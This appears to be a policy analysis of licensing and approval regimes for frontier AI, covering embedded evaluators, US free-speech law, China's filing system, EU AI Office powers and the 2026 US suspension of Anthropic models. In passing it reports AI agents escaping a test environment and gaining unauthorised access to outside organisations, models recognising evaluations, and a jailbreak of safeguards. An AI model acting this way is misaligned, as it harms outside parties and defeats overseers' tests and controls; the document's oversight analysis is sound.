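The NRC's engineers understand what a reactor is and have spent decades studying how one can fail. A gatekeeper for AI would start with much less knowledge. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) drew on Carpenter's long study of the FDA to ask whether a system like drug approval could work for frontier models. They thought the necessary conditions might not exist yet but could develop.

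### Tests tied to a veto

Under approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell define it, a regulator requires a company to run tests and uses the results to decide whether it may go ahead. A government can also require tests without the power to refuse anyone, or grant licences without requiring tests. Combining the two makes companies test more than they would have chosen to, because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence before a launch than they do. Drug companies also have a reason to behave well, because they earn more from their newest products than from old ones and will need the same agency's approval for the next one. AI developers replace their models far more often, so they would have at least as strong a reason.

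Approval suits drugs partly because of how medicine is organised. A drug is a specific molecule with a known sponsor. Its trials take place in hospitals, where many people outside the company see them, and insurers rarely pay for a drug that lacks approval. Reviewers also know to look for harms such as liver damage, which they can count across thousands of patients. Carpenter and Ezell saw two main obstacles to regulating AI in the same way. Rules on testing and release would be hard to enforce, and there are no established signs for judging whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

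### What counts as a new model

Unlike an approved molecule, a model can change after release, because its developer may train it further and other companies build software around it. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, said in October that better surrounding software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A gatekeeper could therefore approve a model on good evidence and still not know what it can do in another company's product.

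Drug regulators have a partial answer to this. A company needs permission to make a major change to how it manufactures an approved drug. In 2022 Congress also let the FDA approve a plan for future changes to a medical device along with the device itself, which is useful for devices that contain AI. A law on frontier models could require a new review after a certain amount of further training. Officials could measure that fairly easily, but the rule would not catch clever software that someone else added.

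A bigger difficulty is that a model can do harm before anyone releases it, whereas a failed drug normally sits on a shelf. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they might deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on the finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and response to warnings as on the model.

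If Apollo is right, a gatekeeper that judged only releases would miss some of the worst cases. To catch them, it would also need authority over training and internal use, perhaps through the separate licences that Smith proposed. The FDA is a partial precedent, since it can stop a drug trial years before it considers approving the drug for sale. But this authority would put government inspectors inside companies' research, a much larger intrusion than checking a finished product.

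### Unknown harms and harms that spread

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks with known probabilities from cases where people can list what might happen but cannot say how likely it is. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may be worse than the second case because some possible harms are not on anyone's list. They compare red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, with the stress tests financial regulators ran before 2008. Those tests left out a large enough fall in house prices because nobody had thought to include one.

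The events of 2026 showed that an AI system can attack another company's computers, but they don't establish how likely the next harm is. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market without predicting its effect on unborn children, because the company had the burden of proof and its evidence was poor. A gatekeeper can guard against harms it hasn't listed in the same way, but if evidence about every frontier model is poor, this approach would block them all.

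Unlike most drugs, a misused model can harm people other than its user, and copies can spread across borders. Carpenter and Ezell expect some development to move to countries with weaker rules. An American refusal already has no effect on a strong Chinese model whose weights, the numbers that training produces, are free to download. Carpenter and Ezell are still hopeful, partly because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre operators could notice it. They also note that European drug regulators, who once had looser rules than the FDA, became stricter over time instead of lowering American standards. Training methods that need less computing power would weaken the first point, and the European change took decades.

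Carpenter and Ezell favour learning from lighter rules before adopting a veto. American drug law developed this way, since the 1906 act only let the government intervene against drugs already on sale. They admit that this approach is risky if the first serious lesson is a catastrophe. Approving a product on condition that the company studies it further is also risky. They cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments five years later.

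### The available evidence

Capability tests measure what a model can do. The non-profit evaluator METR, for example, gives models mostly software tasks and records how long skilled people need for each. A model's "time horizon" is the task length, measured in that human time, at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Safeguard tests measure whether the protections around a model hold. Testers may try to talk the model into helping with a weapon, or check whether a company's monitors notice when it misbehaves.

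Developers also publish risk reports, which combine such results with an argument that the remaining danger is acceptable. An outside reviewer can agree with the argument and still dispute an important part of it. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered the risk that AI will speed up the development of more powerful AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. If a law attached consequences to such a threshold, that disagreement could decide the case.

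Until recently, the evaluators who checked these reports had little information to work from. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented. The possibility of a veto could still have influenced what the reviewers wrote.

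### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced a different arrangement, already under way, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the information and report their conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

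METR's evaluators worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. In findings published on 5 November, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

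Readers cannot check much of this. METR's evaluators disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers." They were free to publish their main conclusions and describe the kind of evidence withheld. A gatekeeper with only the public version would be in a similar position to a surveillance judge reading an affidavit, though METR is an outsider with less reason to mislead.

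OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named them as Apollo, METR, the research lab Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of the agreements at OpenAI.

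| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk assessors | Limited to agreed topics | A handful of models and selected tests |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Material in preset categories | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |

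OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

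Employees can tell an outsider what to look for, so the rules on conversations with them could matter a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research's terms, which bar Apollo from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say that it declined. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work essential.

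OpenAI invited all of these evaluators. It approves Transluce's staff and decides whether they get more access, although Transluce will publish a record of its requests and OpenAI's answers. Transluce must send its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, while the public gets a redacted version. Its staff take no payment from OpenAI, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. Goodfire is harder to classify as a check on OpenAI, since OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of its work, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work.

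FDA reviewers can see a company's data without relying on its goodwill. A law could give AI evaluators similar rights and require that their unredacted reports go to the gatekeeper, as the FRONTIER Act would. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

### Why the results are hard to read

Researchers usually don't tell patients in a drug trial whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, because knowing may change what the patients report. Hiding a test from an AI model is getting difficult. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Such a model may still behave in a test as it would anywhere else, but its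 good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it will behave with real users.

Car regulators have faced a cruder version of this problem. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. The equivalent for AI is to examine records of what models did in ordinary use, which an evaluator can do only from inside the company. Apollo plans to do this with OpenAI's models, looking for attempts to evade control during internal work.

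Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. Cotra worries that talk of auditing companies' safety claims is premature, because the claims are not yet precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute.

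Capability tests are better developed, but they are most reliable when a model succeeds. A failure may only mean that the tester used poor surrounding software or gave up too early. METR (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. To find a model's limit, testers need tasks that would take a skilled person several days, and these are expensive to write and to try out on people.

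Good data can also support more than one conclusion. In its work at Anthropic, METR estimated the company's progress on a set of benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When it included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The statisticians and the neurologists had a similar dispute over aducanumab, but the FDA had two trials designed to answer its question.

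### Ten months is a long time

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If an agency had begun a ten-month review that day, three successors (Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6) would have appeared before the review ended, assuming the agency allowed their release. METR (2026) estimates that time horizons on its tasks double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow almost sevenfold in ten months, so the agency would be approving a model far behind those awaiting review.

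An AI review need not take that long. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of drug approval comes from the experiments, not the agency's decision, and AI testers do not have to follow patients for months or years. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and time horizons would grow by about 60 per cent over such a period. Evaluators already inside a company could also start long before a model is finished. Reviewing each release within a few weeks seems possible for well-understood dangers, but probably not for the ones Cotra describes.

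A gatekeeper would also need staff. The two main government institutes were small by the available figures, which are a little old. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in fiscal 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Both belong to departments that also promote the AI industry, and both began by testing models under voluntary agreements with developers.

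METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so a single non-profit may have more to spend than the American institute. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. A new AI agency would need far fewer for a handful of frontier developers, but it would have to hire from the same small group of experts as the companies. If it relied on outside evaluators instead, it would depend on their judgement as the FISA court depends on the FBI's.

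### Whether a ban would restrain speech

An American developer could fight a ban by arguing that releasing a model is a form of speech. Courts are especially hostile to a "prior restraint", which stops speech before it happens. The leading case on licensing is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland convicted Ronald Freedman of showing a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors, even though they admitted they would have approved it. If the censors had refused the film, he would have had to go to court himself, with no assurance of a quick ruling.

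The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. It held that a censor must, within a short fixed period, either license a film or go to court to stop it, and must prove there that the law does not protect the film. Any ban before the ruling must be brief, and the ruling must be prompt. In a 1971 case about imported photographs, the Court applied these limits by giving customs officials 14 days to start proceedings and the judge 60 days to decide.

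If these rules applied to AI, the 1962 drug law would be a poor model. An agency could not block a release by staying silent or leave it to the developer to sue. The Commerce Department would have to take each refusal to a judge within days or weeks and bear the burden of proof, so prior approval would work much like American merger control.

Judges came close to applying *Freedman* to software in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government said he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint on source code, the version of a program that people write and read, because they lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The ruling therefore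 binds nobody, but a developer facing export controls on a model would cite it.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think approval regulation would survive a First Amendment challenge. They argue that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms, which researchers discuss with one another, but not its weights. The panel in Bernstein's case did not extend protection to object code, which instructs a machine instead of communicating with people, and weights are similar. Even if courts did protect weights, Mark and Scher expect them to accept approval regulation as an "administrative prior restraint", because the agency's procedures would give developers enough protection.

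They are less confident about classifying AI research as secret. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They also warn that an agency would need clear authority from Congress, and that the usual rulemaking process may be too slow for AI.

The opposing view focuses on what models produce. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment protects much AI-generated text, partly because users have a right to receive it and to use it in their own speech. If so, banning a model also blocks a great deal of lawful speech in advance, and it matters no more that weights are numbers than that a film is a strip of plastic. The courts have not settled this. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that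 a chatbot's output was speech.

The procedure a gatekeeper must follow may depend on its reason for banning a model. A court is more likely to see censorship if the gatekeeper objects to what the model tells people, such as how to make a pathogen, than if it objects to something the model does, such as breaking into computers on its own. In a 2002 case about permits for large events in Chicago's parks, the Supreme Court held that a licensing rule that ignores the content of speech does not need *Freedman*'s full procedure. Under such a rule, a developer would have to go to court itself and seek ordinary judicial review.

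## China's filing system and the EU's AI Office

China checks AI services before the public can use them, largely by judging the text they generate. This is the kind of licensing American courts distrust most. The European Union has no approval step for AI models, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to act against a model already on the market and, in extreme cases, demand its recall.

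### From filing to licensing in China

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator and censor, issued interim measures on generative AI together with six other government bodies. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. In practice this requirement applies to almost every public chatbot and image generator.

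Formally, a filing is not a licence, because the measures rely on earlier rules for recommendation algorithms, which let a company launch first and file within ten working days. But the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise reports in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that the CAC added a second, much tougher procedure for generative AI. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024. One said that practice had come first and formal lawmaking might follow.

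For this second procedure, a developer submits its safety assessment, user agreement, rules for labeling training data, list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials at the provincial cyberspace office accounts to try the model before release. If they dislike the answers, the developer retrains the model and tries again, sometimes several times. Apps that only connect to a model already on the list need just a simpler registration with the local office.

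Scholars disagree about whether China's filing system amounts to registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' view that companies now merely register, while Matt Sheehan thought officials were running a licensing system by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Lawyers' accounts in Bit Wise's article fit Sheehan's description better. A public service needs the CAC's approval before it launches, and it stays offline if the CAC does nothing.

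### The question banks

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, describes how to test a service. It is formally voluntary, but it is meant to support the filing system. Under the standard, each developer should build three banks of questions and update them at least once a month.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
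|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that might draw out harmful content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last bank stops a developer from passing with a model that refuses to discuss politics at all. Its questions must cover subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs," and the model has to answer them acceptably. The standard also bars developers from using a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of a sample from it contains "illegal and unhealthy" information.

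An acceptable answer contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values," including subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. Most of the others involve commercial wrongs or individual rights such as privacy, and the last two are inaccuracy and unhelpfulness in sensitive fields such as medicine. A clause on legally prohibited content might cover instructions for making a weapon, but no category covers a model that breaks into computers on its own or deceives its developer.

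The 90 per cent pass mark is reasonable for censorship. It applies to the model's raw output, and companies then add keyword filters that catch many of the remaining bad answers. If an offensive sentence still gets through, officials can order the company to delete it. The same mark would be too low for questions about pathogens, because a model could pass while giving useful help one time in ten. Regulators could use the Chinese filing procedure to check for catastrophic risk, but they would have to replace nearly all of the test.

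### How many services pass

The number of services that had completed the full filing rose from 302 at the end of 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*) to 748 at the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026) and 1,245 by 31 October 2026 (CAC, *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services*, 2026). By then, 955 apps had completed the lighter registration, according to the CAC announcement.

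ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* puts the usual wait at two to five months. In February 2026, officials in Beijing, the city with the most filed models, said they had cut the average to two months by offering companies one-to-one guidance (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026).

The CAC publishes only the filings it approves, whereas the American surveillance court also publishes a count of its refusals. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it is not really possible to fail the Chinese process, because a company that does not pass adjusts its model and tries again. Some companies may keep trying for a long time, and others may give up without anyone outside knowing.

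Most new versions do not seem to need a fresh filing, with its two-month wait. Under the standard, developers should repeat their own assessment after an important upgrade, and ChinaTalk notes that version updates generally do not appear in the registry. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to only one of more than 1,100 existing filings. The system keeps pace with the industry partly because regulators examine a service closely once and leave most later checks to the company, whose model may by then be very different.

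The filing system also leaves out much of what worries people about frontier models. ChinaTalk lists internal company use, military research and overseas operations as outside its scope. The CAC enforces the filing rules through market crackdowns. *AI Monthly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first stage of one campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, but it does not give the number that had skipped filing.

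### Whether a rejected developer can sue

China's Administrative Litigation Law lets a company sue an agency that refuses it a licence or ignores its application for one. Whether that helps an AI developer depends on how the law classifies a filing, and Chinese legal scholars disagree about this. *A Review of the Dilemma Faced by Algorithmic Recommendation Service Regarding Filing Obligations* (Liu, 2025) describes four theories of algorithm filing: a licence, an official confirmation, a notification, or a "factual act" by which the state gathers information without changing anyone's rights.

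Liu prefers the fourth theory, which would probably make a lawsuit hardest, because Chinese courts generally turn away complaints about acts that do not affect the plaintiff's rights. Wang (2023), in *The Types of Administrative Filing in Practice and the Path to the Rule of Law*, took the opposite view before the AI measures existed, arguing that filings are administrative acts and that a filing duty should give officials information without forbidding anyone to do anything. On that view, a developer kept offline for months would have a reasonable case, and could add that the algorithm rules oblige the CAC to accept a complete file.

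The practical obstacles are larger. If officials keep asking a developer for more changes, it has no refusal to challenge in court, and it will need the same officials' goodwill for its next product. The CAC is also the office of a Communist Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping, and Chinese courts answer to the Party too. It is hard to imagine a large AI company suing, even though it may have the legal right.

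### What the Commission can do to a model

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models to document them, though they do not need permission to launch them. Makers of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents.

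For the first year the Commission could not enforce these duties. Its AI Office, the department in charge, instead held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers, most of whom had signed a voluntary code of practice. The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Gao (2026), in *EU AI Regulation Enters the "Substantive Enforcement" Stage*, sets them out by article:

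| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and, if necessary, obtain access to it |
| 93 | Call for corrective measures, up to withdrawal or recall |
| 101 | Fine the developer |

The articles give the Commission powers that roughly escalate. It may evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or if the documents leave doubt about whether the developer has complied. It can hire outside experts to do this and request access to the model, including its source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled where that is "necessary and appropriate," a test almost as loose as the public interest standard that Coase criticised in radio licensing.

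Article 93 says that the Commission may "request" these steps, and the Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). For a developer with €20 billion in sales, that would be €600 million, or about eleven days' revenue. A company might pay that to keep its best model on sale, but it would be defying the regulator of one of its largest markets, which could presumably fine it again. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing to answer an information request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

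The Act protects the developer as well. The Commission has to hear its side before imposing a fine, and the developer has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend the decision, so a developer that wanted to keep selling during the case would need an interim order from the court. The case could be long, since the General Court took four years to annul the Commission's ban on the O2 merger.

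The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, has delayed other parts of the Act. Rules for "high-risk" uses of AI now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). While the package was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay did not directly affect Articles 91 to 93. Even before the Omnibus, the Act gave models on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

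### The scientific panel

The Act also creates a panel of experts to advise the AI Office. The Commission chooses the members, who must be independent of AI developers. In 2025 it invited applications for 60 places with renewable two-year terms. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the most advanced category, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert" with its reasons. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer on its behalf.

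The panel can raise a danger nobody has asked it about, which neither FDA committees nor the American reviewers of pathogen research could normally do. But the Commission does not have to act on an alert, and the panel can only warn about dangers it knows of. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face from "a company blog post," Gao reports. The Commission has since opened separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models.

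### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Makers of the most advanced models received additional questions about systemic risk. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU.

The AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links the requests to the Hugging Face attack and to an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had decided that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a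 Commission spokesman, asked about the incidents, said the Commission could "in extreme cases" "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models." By early December the Commission had apparently not fined anyone or tried to remove a model.

The EU's AI Office may not have authority in these cases, because lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers them, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI's agent escaped from a test environment, and the Act exempts models used only for research and development before they reach the market. If that exemption applies, the EU's strongest powers start after the stage at which one of the most serious incidents of 2026 occurred. China's filing rules have the same gap because they apply only to services offered to the public.

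### Comparing the two gatekeepers

Neither the CAC nor the AI Office is independent in the way a court is. The CAC carries out the policy of the Party leadership, and there is no public sign that it has ever approved a service its superiors opposed. EU commissioners serve five-year terms, and the treaties forbid them to take instructions from governments. But the AI Office is an ordinary Commission department, so the commissioners can overrule its engineers. The Commission's independence will be easier to judge when it has to decide whether to restrict an American company's best model, because Washington has threatened tariffs over EU digital rules.

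Chinese officials have far more practice than the EU's AI Office. They have completed well over a thousand filings and fully test every service they approve, but they have mostly learned how to judge content. The AI Office's remit is closer to the dangers of frontier models, but its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office's right to hire outside experts will help if the companies haven't already hired them.

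A Chinese developer waits months before its service earns anything. In Europe a model is on sale from the first day, so the public bears the risk of any delay by the regulator. More than three months after the first requests, the Commission had announced no findings. The burden of proof also falls on the developer in China, who must satisfy the official, whereas in Europe the Commission must build a case that could survive in court.

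In China, Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft the standard that they have to meet, alongside a research institute of the police ministry. They brought expertise the state needed, and the standard's political requirements are not lenient. Capture by politicians is a greater concern than capture by industry. Human Rights in China (2026), an advocacy group, says that political requirements are increasingly part of the design of Chinese AI systems. This can happen without any corruption of the filing system, because the system is meant to enforce those requirements.

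The AI Office has less reason to be lenient with the companies it watches most closely, since the largest are American. Acting against a European developer would be harder, because the Commission also wants Europe to have AI companies of its own.

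## The US orders against Anthropic in 2026

The European Commission has apparently not yet used its recall power, but the US government took two Anthropic models off the market in a single evening in June 2026. It had no AI statute to act under and used export controls instead, without a judge taking part. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic from its supply chain, and that decision has since gone before two courts.

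### An order on a Friday evening

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected organisations. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Mythos reportedly found weaknesses in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its newer Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), American and British government testers and several private organisations had helped the company try to break those safeguards over thousands of hours of testing.

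At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without an export licence, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. It had no way to separate American users from the rest, so it shut off both models for everyone before midnight.

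Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government did not publish it. In *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, Brown cites an Axios report that the White House acted on an urgent warning from Amazon. Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, and said the jailbreak gave access to capabilities that threatened national security. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the aim was to keep people from getting a "cyber weapon."

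Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence. As far as it could tell, the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with Amazon's research, because people who defend computer systems need models to find and fix flaws.

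The government's worry had some basis, though. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, pointed out that users have jailbroken every AI model so far. If Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic had said in April, Fable might be too. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a general way around the safeguards.

Anthropic objected mainly to the procedure. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Even a drug company whose approval is suspended in an emergency gets a hearing afterwards, whereas Anthropic had no written reasons to answer.

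### Export law as a recall power

The Commerce Department's authority probably came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. According to Just Security, a website on national security law, it also lets the department privately "inform" a company that it needs a licence. Officials had often sent such notices about computer chips going to China, but never about access to an AI model.

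Lutnick cited two legal provisions, and neither fit his order well. The first covers military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. His order covered people from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models served. The second allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. The essay also suggested that Anthropic might have escaped the order through an exemption for widely distributed software. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

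Export law also shaped the remedy. Commerce officials could require a licence for foreigners but could not order a repair to the safeguards. Americans could have kept using Fable if Anthropic had been able to identify them, so the full recall was a side effect. Brown asked why a dangerous tool would be safe in the hands of Americans. The think tank R Street Institute added that export controls depend on physical goods that officials can count and trace, and software cannot be tracked that way.

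Very few people had to agree to the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agency had formally reviewed it and that the law did not require such a review. Congress has also exempted most decisions under the act from the 1946 law that companies normally use to challenge agencies. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic did not bring such a challenge, but Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, did sue.

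Anthropic negotiated instead. On 26 June the department let a limited number of vetted users return to Mythos 5. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

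According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. This standard is at least as vague as the "public interest" test in radio licensing. Another developer could not tell from that standard which safeguard had been too weak or what would have satisfied the department.

### A voluntary review

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. It set up a framework in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, so that officials can check its hacking abilities and other security risks. Agencies were to develop benchmarks for deciding which models the framework covers. Trump expressly ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." In late June the government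 had still not published the procedures, standards or definitions, according to HSF Kramer.

By then officials were already influencing the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Around 25 June, news organisations reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the launch, starting with a small group of approved organisations, while officials examined security concerns. DW, the German broadcaster, also reported that the government wanted to limit initial access to vetted partners. No published order required OpenAI to agree, but Fable was offline at the time, and OpenAI could see what Commerce was able to do to a model after release.

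Brown argues that Trump's rejection of licensing means nothing if officials can severely restrict a model without clearance whenever they become alarmed. HSF Kramer also doubted that the review was really voluntary, given the threat of export controls. LawAI's phrase "de facto licensing" fits the GPT-5.6 case well, because a developer that launches without the government's agreement takes a large commercial risk even though it breaks no rule.

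Fable's case is worse than licensing in one respect. A drug company can generally rely on an approval until the FDA produces new evidence. Anthropic had given the government an early look at the model and worked with officials to reduce the risks, and Axios reported that officials had not objected to the release, but this protected the model for only three days.

There is also a reasonable case for the voluntary scheme. Congress had given no agency the power to review models before release, and a model that finds software flaws can do damage on its first day. A review of up to 30 days is much shorter than a drug review or the usual wait for a Chinese filing. HSF Kramer thought Anthropic's experience showed that cooperation might bring "faster and more favorable outcomes than litigation." Officials and a developer can discuss a weakness privately, without telling criminals how to exploit it.

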